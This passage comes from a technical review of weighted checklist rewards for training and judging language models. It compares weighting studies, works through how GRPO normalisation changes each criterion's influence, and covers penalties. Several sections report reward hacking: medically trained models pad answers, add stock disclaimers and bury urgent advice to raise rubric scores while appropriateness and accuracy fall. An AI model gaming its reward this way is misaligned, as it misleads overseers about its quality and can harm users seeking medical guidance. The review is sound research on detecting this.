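ICW has the highest figure for all three models, and in 14 of the 15 results across the paper's three benchmarks. Yang and colleagues emphasise the smallest model, which improved by 40.87% with their weights and 14.12% with equal weights. Because the model started low, these relative gains amount to 6.8 and 2.4 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, which started much higher, gained 4.2 points with their weights and 1.6 with equal weights.

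GPT-4.1 both set the training weights and judged the final answers. Training with its weights may produce answers that GPT-4.1 rates higher than other judges would, which would exaggerate the advantage over equal weights. This can't explain all the results, because a rival method that averages weights from several direct requests to GPT-4.1 still did worse in 14 of the 15 comparisons. A test with a different model or people as the final judge would be more convincing. The benchmarks also measure overall quality, so they don't show whether the trained models met more of the essential criteria or just wrote generally better answers.

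### Two studies in which weights made little difference

*From Structure to Validity* found no consistent gain from either a hierarchy of groups or RRD's weights. The table shows how often the better answer in a pair scored higher with each of its two judges:

| Scoring method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat weighted sum | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Hierarchy of groups | 72.60% | 71.33% |
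| Flat sum with RRD's weights | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Hierarchy with RRD's weights | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The only improvement over the flat weighted sum is 0.27 points, or about two of the study's 750 RubricBench pairs. The flat sum already includes weights, because a language model gave each criterion an importance score from 1 to 5. The study therefore compares one kind of weighting with others and can't show whether weights are better than no weights.

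The two papers agree on RubricBench, the benchmark they share. Yang and colleagues also found hardly any difference there, with accuracies of 0.778 for weights from a direct request and 0.780 for RRD's weights. RRD's weights did better by two or more points on three other benchmarks, so testing only on RubricBench could easily fail to show their value.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents run a simulated online clothes shop, mostly for 30 to 45 days. The score gives a weight of 0.7 to business results, 0.2 to reliability (prompt shipping and proper refunds) and 0.1 to continuity (attending to the shop throughout). The table gives the scores under these weights and two alternatives. The human scores for the alternatives were calculated for this report from the published components.

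| | Business | Reliability | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Business only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.573 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.440 |
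| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.398 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.226 |
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 | 0.777 | 0.599 |

The top four models and the last one keep their ranks under all three weightings. The only change is that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swap ranks when reliability has a weight of 0.4. Raghuvanshi and colleagues conclude that the ranking is essentially stable.

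Most of that stability follows from the component scores. Every model scored 1.000 on continuity, so the weight on continuity has no effect on the order. In every pair of models except Gemini and GPT, the model that scored higher on business also scored higher on reliability, so no choice of positive weights could reverse their order. GPT overtakes Gemini once the weight on reliability is more than about 53% of the weight on business.

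The comparison with people is more fragile, and the published sensitivity test leaves it out. Human experts beat the best model by 0.708 to 0.700 because they were more reliable. If only business counts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads by 0.614 to 0.599. The paper's claim that people outscored every model therefore depends on giving reliability at least about a sixth of the weight of business. (It also depends on which human attempts count, since using each task's earliest completed attempt lowers the human average to 0.656.)

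### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used require a separate decision on every pair of answers, and several deliberately include answers that differ only subtly, so one misplaced weight can lead to the wrong choice. A ranking of models averages many scores, 99 per model in StoreBench. If new weights moved each score up or down by 10 points at random, an average over 100 scores would typically move by only 1 point.

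Score changes caused by different weights cancel out in the average only if they are random. If a model regularly leaves out the essential point and makes up for it with extras, heavier weights on the essential criteria will lower its score on almost every prompt, and the average will fall just as much. Training has the same problem, because it compares individual answers to one prompt and repeats the comparison thousands of times.

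The benefit of unequal weights also depends on the type of checklist. It can be large when a list mixes facts with headings and friendly closings, but it is almost zero when all the items are equally essential facts. StoreBench uses three broad components instead of a checklist, and good agents tend to do well on both of the components that vary. Its result is therefore weak evidence about a list of 20 criteria that may be largely unrelated.

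### Weighting by the judge's confidence

Conformal weighting addresses a different problem, which is that the judge's verdicts are more trustworthy on some criteria than on others. It gives those criteria more weight. The method builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses cases with known answers to work out how far to trust a model's confidence.

A judge can be more confident about a criterion that matters less. For example, it can easily confirm that an answer mentions naproxen, but it may be much less sure whether "you might want to check with someone" counts as advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist. Weighting by confidence would then favor the naproxen criterion, even though the advice matters more to the user. Such weighting makes the score less noisy, but it may also shift the score towards whatever is easy to verify.

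Multiplying each criterion's importance by the judge's confidence can reward vague answers if the weights change from answer to answer. Suppose Answer Y hinted at asking someone, and the judge was so unsure that the criterion's weight fell to 0. Y would then earn all 10 remaining points and score 1.00, compared with 0.67 if the judge had been confident that the advice was missing. Sending uncertain verdicts on heavy criteria to a second judge or a person would avoid this but require more judging.

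### Little evidence about penalties

None of these experiments tests whether a negative weight is the right size. Yang and colleagues allow only weights of zero or more, and when a criterion describes a fault, they tell the model to judge the value of avoiding it. *From Structure to Validity* uses importance scores from 1 to 5. Aich and colleagues ignore the sign when they rank criteria by weight, and they leave out checklists with penalties when they redistribute weight.

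Such a comparison can still include a fault if it is reworded as a positive criterion for avoiding it. But faults can be rare. If 2% of answers to the ibuprofen question give a dose, only about 4% of random pairs contain one answer that does and one that doesn't. The weight for that fault can affect the result only on those pairs, so a benchmark would need to include many faulty answers on purpose to show whether −5.00 is better than −2.00 or −10.00.

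## What a weighted sum rewards a model for learning

A common worry about training on checklist scores is that the model will chase the criteria worth 5.00 and neglect those worth 1.00. The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Proportional reward: meeting a criterion earns a reward in proportion to its weight.
- Competition: improving on one criterion leaves less room for the others, because learning capacity or answer length is limited or because the criteria conflict.
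- Equal ease: every criterion is equally easy to improve.

If all three assumptions hold, effort spent on a heavy criterion adds five times as much to the score as the same effort spent on a light one. The assumption of equal ease usually fails, and the other two hold only in some cases.

### The same problem with teachers' pay

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the classic version of this argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks, but can measure the results of only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not creative thinking, so critics expect the teacher to drill those skills at the expense of creative thinking.

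In their model, the best rate of pay for test results is a fraction. The bottom half adjusts for risk and noisy measurement, and the top half is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

B₁ is what a little more effort on basic skills is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of teaching thinking skills rises as the teacher does more of it. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the numerator is 0.5. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the numerator is 1, so the untested task is no reason to pay less for test results. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for test results than if the tasks were unrelated.

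The result therefore depends on the tasks competing for effort. In the extreme case, only the teacher's total effort matters, not how it is divided, and the teacher works at both tasks only if a little more effort earns the same in each. If effort raised every pass rate on a checklist equally, weights of 5.00 and 1.00 would break that condition, and the light criteria would get no effort until more effort on the heavy ones stopped raising their pass rates. The teacher has less incentive to teach creative thinking than a model has to meet a light criterion, because creative thinking earns the teacher nothing, while a light criterion still earns the model 1.00.

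### Do the criteria compete?

The criteria on the ibuprofen checklist hardly compete with each other. An answer can state the bleeding risk, tell the user to ask first and include all five extras in about a hundred words. Learning to meet some criteria probably also helps a model meet others. For example, a model that learns to consider which blood thinner the user takes is more likely to mention bleeding.

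Competition is more likely when answers reach a length limit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science checklists. Late in ordinary training, every answer to the science questions reached the limit, so the model could add something only by leaving something else out.

Some training methods punish long answers severely. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gives a reward of 0 to any answer over the length limit. If an answer has 13 of 15 points, adding text to meet a light criterion worth 1 point increases the expected reward only if it raises the risk of going over the limit by less than 1 in 14, or about 7%. For an answer with 8 points that could meet a heavy criterion worth 5, the threshold is 5 in 13, or about 38%. A strict limit therefore favours heavy criteria, which is consistent with the neglect argument.

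However, a model can sometimes do better on hard criteria without writing more. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* trained models with a reward that accounts for each criterion's difficulty. In medicine and science, these models beat models trained with ordinary GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including all the harder ones, and typically wrote shorter answers.

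Criteria can also conflict directly. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with one reward for a correct solution and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Within roughly the first 100 steps, the model earned almost the full reward for length, while its correctness dropped before recovering. The two rewards had equal weights, so the weights don't explain why the model learned to keep its answers short first.

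### Easy points come first

The obvious explanation is that writing less is easier than getting better at maths. What a policy gains from improving on a criterion is

gain in points = weight × increase in pass rate

Raising the pass rate of a hard criterion weighted 5.00 from 10% to 15% adds an average of 0.25 points per answer. Raising the pass rate of an easy criterion weighted 1.00 from 20% to 60% adds 0.40. If both improvements take the same amount of training, training on the easy criterion raises the score more, even though it has only a fifth of the weight.

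*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the same argument using medical advice. When a checklist gives equal points for correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care and for reminding them to stay hydrated, the reminder is the easier way to gain points, because the model already knows how to write it, while the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model can't do reliably. Giving the decision five times the weight would help, but not if it were ten times as hard to improve.

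The paper tested this incentive before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

| Edit | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |

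Paraphrasing should not change the score, so differences of about one point are probably noise. Deleting the most important advice therefore barely lowered the score, and an answer that dropped it and added a name scored well above the original. The test measures which edits raise the reward, but a policy would still have to find them during training.

Lowering the weight of an easy reward doesn't necessarily make a model pursue it less. Liu and colleagues kept the weight for correctness at 1 and reduced the weight for length in a second, larger model. Under GRPO, the share of answers over the length limit on AIME, a maths competition, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25. The weights influenced the model only once the ratio between them was large enough to offset the difference in difficulty between the two rewards.

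### How GRPO turns scores into advantages

The assumption that reward is proportional to weight sounds like a matter of definition, since the checklist adds up weights. But GRPO doesn't train on the raw score. It works in four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and a judge scores them.
2. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
3. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This gives the answer's advantage.
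4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

In an example with four answers to the ibuprofen question, all four state the bleeding risk and advise asking first, and two also mention naproxen, a criterion with a weight of 1.00. Those two score 11 points and the others score 10. The average is 10.5, so each answer is 0.5 points from the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1 to the answers that mention naproxen and −1 to those that don't.

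Now suppose all four answers mention naproxen, but only two advise asking first, a criterion with a weight of 5.00. The scores are 11, 11, 6 and 6, so each is 2.5 points from the average. The standard deviation is also 2.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out a criterion's weight when it is the only criterion that varies within a group.

Weights matter again when both criteria vary. Suppose the four answers cover every combination:

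| Answer | Points | Distance from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises asking first and mentions naproxen | 11 | +3 | +1.18 |
| Advises asking first only | 10 | +2 | +0.78 |
| Mentions naproxen only | 6 | −2 | −0.78 |
| Neither | 5 | −3 | −1.18 |

The standard deviation is √6.5, or 2.55. Mentioning naproxen now raises an answer's advantage by 1 ÷ 2.55, or 0.39, and advising the user to ask first raises it by 5 ÷ 2.55, or 1.96. The ratio is 5 to 1, which matches the weights. When only the naproxen criterion varied, passing it instead of failing it raised the advantage by 2, so the criterion has lost about four fifths of its influence.

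GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so training reinforces the second answer in the table as a whole, including its failure to mention naproxen. On average, training still favours mentioning naproxen, but only slightly because that criterion has a small weight. The heavily weighted criteria determine which answers training reinforces.

Yang and colleagues prove in *Rubric Dropout* that a score's divisor also cancels out if it is the same for the whole group. Adding a criterion that every answer meets therefore doesn't affect training, although it dilutes the other weights in a benchmark score. Subtracting a penalty also produces the same advantages as rewording it as a positive criterion, because the two scores differ only in scale and by a constant.

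### When the weights lose control

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, so an answer that wins by 1 point gets the same advantage as one that wins by 10.

Larger groups can behave similarly if one part of the reward supplies nearly all the variation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave AI agents an extra reward for prediction and tested three weights for it across a tenfold range. The largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 at all three weights, with no trend, and training collapsed every time. Cutting the weight to a tenth would therefore have changed very little.

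When several criteria vary, their spread and correlation affect training as well as rankings. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes how adding up rewards before normalising them implicitly gives the more variable ones extra weight. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that positive correlations between parts of the reward increase the standard deviation GRPO divides by, which makes the advantages smaller.

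Suppose the advice to ask first and each of the five extras on the ibuprofen checklist have a pass rate of 50%. If all the verdicts are independent, the advice raises an answer's advantage by 1.83 and each extra raises it by 0.37. If answers instead include either all five extras or none, the advice and the set of extras each raise the advantage by 1.41. Training then pushes the model towards long answers as strongly as towards the essential advice.

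### Criteria that teach nothing

If every answer in a group meets a criterion, or every answer fails it, that criterion has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, whatever its weight. If this is true of every criterion, all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that many important criteria are ones the policy already meets or can't yet reach, and that the criteria separating its answers are not necessarily the heaviest. If the policy meets a criterion 1% of the time, the results on that criterion will differ within only about 15% of groups of 16 answers, compared with 81% if it meets the criterion 10% of the time. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when all the answers in a group scored the same, it was almost always because they all fully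 met the checklist, not because the checklist was too hard.

For criteria that do vary, one can estimate the strength of the push by multiplying each answer's verdict by how far its score is above or below the average, and averaging the results over many answers. If the criteria are independent, this gives w × p(1 − p), where w is the weight and p the pass rate. The push is 0.24 for a criterion with a weight of 5.00 and a pass rate of 5%, and 0.25 for one with a weight of 1.00 and a pass rate of 50%. A heavy criterion therefore gets a weaker push than a light one only if the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes it.

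This limits the argument about easy points. In the earlier example, the hard criterion starts at a 10% pass rate and gets a push of 0.45, while the easy one starts at 20% and gets 0.16. The easy one can gain 40 percentage points while the hard one gains 5 only if the easy one's pass rate responds more than 20 times as strongly to the same push. That is plausible when the easy criterion requires a stock phrase and the hard one requires clinical reasoning. It is much less plausible when both require facts the model knows equally well, and then the heavy criterion should improve first.

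Dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies the judge's mistakes. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's updates become noisier on prompts where rewards vary little. If 16 answers are equally good but the judge wrongly fails one of them on a light criterion, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. The advantages would be the same for a heavy criterion, so a light weight doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong verdict when nothing else varies.

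### Without the standard deviation

Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. Liu and colleagues name Dr. GRPO and the method used for DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples. In these versions, the advantage is the score minus the group's average, so reward is proportional to weight. Meeting a criterion makes a difference equal to its weight share, regardless of what else varies.

The denominator no longer cancels, so dilution also affects training. The method no longer amplifies tiny differences either, so an occasional wrong verdict does less harm, but the model can more easily neglect criteria with small weights.

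Liu and colleagues saw what looks like that kind of neglect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for the right call and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format:

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |

The numbers for the trained models are averages over five runs. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls almost as well but never learned the format. A plausible reason is that the format reward has a range of 1, while the correctness reward has a range of 6. With the division, format gets a full-sized advantage in any group where correctness doesn't vary. Without the division, the format reward stays small in every group. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training and didn't test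 this explanation.

The division doesn't always matter much. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found no real difference between the two versions on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, when each group had two answers.

### When a penalty makes silence pay

Penalties can also lead a model to neglect a criterion. Suppose the model could add a sentence about other painkillers to its ibuprofen answer. The sentence has a 60% chance of earning 1 point, a 20% chance of including a dose of ibuprofen and losing 5, and a 20% chance of doing neither. Its expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.4 points, so the model scores higher on average if it leaves the sentence out.

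The sentence is worth including only if

chance of earning the points × points > chance of the penalty × size of the penalty

With these chances, the two sides are equal when the penalty is −3.00. If the penalty stays at −5.00, the risk of giving a dose has to be below 12%.

The rule is simpler for a claim that earns points if right and triggers the penalty if wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a mistake. For t = 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, the value used in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a mistake.

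If a correct claim can be worth more than 1 point, the confidence needed is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the points:

| Penalty if wrong | Confidence needed for a 1.00 claim | Confidence needed for a 5.00 claim |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 50% | 17% |
| −3.00 | 75% | 38% |
| −5.00 | 83% | 50% |
| −9.00 | 90% | 64% |

A penalty of −5.00 therefore discourages light claims far more than heavy ones. A model that is 70% sure of two facts should state the one worth 5.00 and leave out the one worth 1.00. This would look like a preference for heavy criteria, even if the answer had room for both facts and neither was harder to learn.

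Exams with negative marking use the same arithmetic. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college admission test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A blind guess earned 0 points on average, and a student who could rule out one option gained about 0.06 points on average by guessing among the rest. A student who dislikes risk might still leave the question blank. Holmstrom and Milgrom model this caution by subtracting a penalty for variance from a worker's average pay.

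Training on average reward doesn't penalize risk itself, so a policy has no reason to avoid it. But the policy needs to know how likely it is to be right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the scoring rule supplies an incentive, not that knowledge. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied when the model Gemma 27B declines to answer. With no stated threshold, it declined when its confidence was below about 39%. With a stated threshold, it was somewhat too cautious, because it gave its own confidence only about two thirds as much weight as the threshold. Researchers set these thresholds in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to training with penalties.

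GRPO's division by the standard deviation can even reverse the incentive. Suppose only one of 16 answers includes the risky sentence, and the others all have the same score. If the sentence earns its point, that answer's advantage is +3.87. If it triggers the penalty, the advantage is −3.87, although the loss is five times as large, because the size of the penalty cancels out when nothing else varies. With a 0.6 chance of the point and a 0.2 chance of the penalty, the average advantage is (0.6 − 0.2) × 3.87, or +1.55, so training encourages a sentence that loses 0.4 points on average. If the other answers' scores vary widely, the divisor is nearly the same in both cases, and the penalty discourages the sentence as intended.

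### Clipping and buying back a penalty

Many training rewards clip negative scores to 0, including the one that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines. Suppose four answers all give a dose and meet none, one, two and three of the light criteria. Their totals are −5, −4, −3 and −2. Without clipping, the best answer gets an advantage of +1.34 and the worst gets −1.34. With clipping, all four score 0, so the policy learns nothing about which is better.

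Clipping also reduces the penalty for mistakes in weak answers. An answer with 2 points can't lose more than 2, so adding the risky sentence about painkillers changes its expected score by 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.2 points, instead of −0.4. Any answer with fewer than 3 points gains on average from taking the risk. Early in training, when most of a policy's answers are poor, the policy might therefore learn to take risks that the penalty should discourage.

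For better answers, the problem is that extras with small weights can offset a penalty. An answer that gives a dose loses 5 points, and the five extras together earn 5 points. This alone doesn't reward giving the dose, because the extras earn the same 5 points in an answer that leaves it out. A policy that can include the extras and leave out the dose will score highest by doing both.

Adding material can raise the expected score even when it makes the error more likely. If a sentence is certain to earn 1.00 point, adding it raises the expected score as long as it increases the chance of giving a dose by less than 20 percentage points. Few doctors would accept that risk for a remark about naproxen. For an extra risk of 1 percentage point to cancel the gain, the penalty would have to be at least 100 points, on a checklist with only 15 points to earn.

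## What models trained on weighted checklists neglect

A model's score on its training checklists normally rises during training, so that score can't show what the model has neglected. Finding that out requires a separate measure, such as a score on criteria the model never trained on or a rating from a judge that hasn't seen the checklist.

### Training with and without weights

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical checklists and tested it on HealthBench. They compared two ways of turning a checklist into a reward. In the first, a judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula adds up the verdicts using hand-set weights, from 0.3 for Optional to 1.0 for Essential. In the second, the judge reads the whole checklist, including the labels, and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, and the paper describes fixed weighted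 sums as potentially brittle.

They also trained the model with parts of the checklists removed, using about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Training checklists | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |

Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points, which suggests that the less important criteria are useful in training. Removing the importance labels did not lower the score and may have raised it slightly. But gaps of a point or two could easily be chance, because the paper reports both 37.2% and 35.9% for what appears to be the same setup.

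Removing the pitfalls, the checklist items that penalize mistakes, made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the language model that wrote the checklists was bad at predicting which mistakes the trained model would make. Penalties for mistakes that the trained model doesn't make can't affect its training.

HealthBench, like the training checklists, mostly rewards an answer for the points it covers. A model that learned to cover more points in long, unfocused answers could still score well, so these results are weak evidence of whether training made the answers worse in other ways.

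### Judges with and without the checklist

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of damage. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. With checklists, it can happen because the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the checklist omits something important.

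They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded answers from different stages of training.

The judge's mistakes were measured on criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit, as the share of that credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the figure for medicine rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, most often giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion.

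A better judge reduced this problem but didn't fix the checklists. When the panel used the checklists, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the checklists, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
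|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how much of the required content an answer included, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

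The judges without a checklist weren't neutral, however. Their instructions listed conciseness and relevance as qualities to rate, and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but a reader who mainly wants completeness might prefer the trained model. Each combination of subject and judge also had only one training run, so some of the differences could be specific to those runs.

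### Which criteria improved

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 medical criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that require an answer to be free of errors or unwanted content held 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group.

| What the criteria check | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
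|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific factual statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The model improved by about 35 percentage points on safety disclaimers, which had less than a tenth of the weight, but by only about 13 on specific factual statements, which had almost half. A model can add the same advice to see a doctor to many different answers, but each factual statement requires it to know something about the case. This fits the argument that models learn to earn the easy points first.

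A category can have a large share of the weight simply by having many criteria, so this isn't a direct test of heavy against light criteria. Factual statements still contributed the most to the higher score, about 6 of the 13.5 points gained, compared with about 3 from disclaimers. The paper doesn't report how often the model met criteria at each weight, which would be the most useful figure for deciding whether models ignore light criteria.

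The last row of the table shows the clearest case of neglect. Answers became slightly more likely to include content the checklist prohibits, such as invented eligibility rules. Longer answers have more chances to break these criteria, which carry too little weight (5.0%) to discourage the extra length much.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where criteria about errors and unwanted content hold 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating without a checklist fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on their own prompts. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that the model's answers to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8. The paper suggests that HealthBench's more balanced criteria explain the weaker pattern, but those criteria can't have affected this rating, because the judges never saw them and the model was the same one, trained on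 the original checklists. It is still unknown whether more penalties in training would prevent the damage, and the paper leaves that to future experiments.

### Higher coverage and less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the scoring formula itself. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on medical checklists of around 30 criteria each. The reward was the usual clipped weighted sum. Each main result is the average of three training runs.

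The researchers scored the models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is based on separate HealthBench criteria that groups of physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states clearly that someone needs emergency care.

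Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at coverage would think the training had worked. Stopping early wouldn't have helped much, since in a repeat of the experiment appropriateness fell by about 20 points within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

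One user in the test wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first requires a suitably urgent recommendation that is neither alarmist nor lost in a long answer. The second requires the model to find out what it needs to know about the baby or explain what to do in each likely situation. In another answer, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters.

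The researchers had already edited the untrained model's answers and found that this kind of answer earned a higher reward. Adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points out of 100, about three times as much as naming an item without analysing it. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's.

The size of the drop in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, but only 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training. GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores overall, and with it the drop was 19.3 points, from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores fell with all three judges, so the decline is probably real, but 28 points shouldn't be read as a precise measurement. In a separate check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly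 less than physicians agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap was largest on criteria about complex responses.

### What restored appropriateness

The researchers retrained the smaller model with one change at a time:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
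| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, scored in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. The grouped version's answers were longer than the shortened ones and still scored almost 8 points higher, so length alone can't explain the decline. Length may still contribute, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

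The penalty for drifting keeps the trained model's word choices close to the untrained model's. At the strength shown, it prevented most of the damage but also most of the gain in coverage.

Scoring the same criteria in groups, or asking the judge for one overall mark, raised both appropriateness and coverage. Each method recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria. The success of the overall mark agrees with what Gunjal and colleagues found.

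### What the failed reweighting shows

The new weights in the table are a direct test of whether better weights can solve the problem. The researchers made four changes:

- They tripled the weight of every criterion tagged as critical, which was 13.5% of all criteria.
- They gave formatting criteria (7.2%) a weight of 0.
- They also gave duplicates (11.3%) a weight of 0.
- They gave criteria about needless tests (2.6%) a weight of −1.

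The other 65.4% kept their weights, and the reward was still a sum. Appropriateness was 25.3 with the new weights and 26.0 with the old ones, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

This shows only that one fairly mild set of weights failed to repair the damage. If the critical criteria originally had average weights, tripling them and removing some of the others raised the critical criteria's share of the positive points from about 14% to 38%. Ordinary criteria still held most of the points. Meeting three ordinary criteria could make up for missing a critical one, and a checklist with 30 criteria has about 20 ordinary ones. To rule out compensation completely, each critical criterion would need a larger weight than all 20 combined.

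The penalty for needless tests, a weight of −1, was probably too small to matter. In one of the training checklists, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the 32 weights average 7.3.

Still, larger weights on the same criteria may not be enough. An answer that meets every critical criterion still earns more by adding extras, so training still encourages longer answers. The checklists also had no criterion against burying important advice. If a judge gives credit for a recommendation that appears after 2,000 characters, tripling that criterion's weight triples the reward for the buried recommendation too.

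The science checklists already had graded weights and penalties, but appropriateness still fell in science, though by less than in medicine. This shows only that having weights doesn't prevent the problem, because nobody compared the same science checklists with and without their weights.

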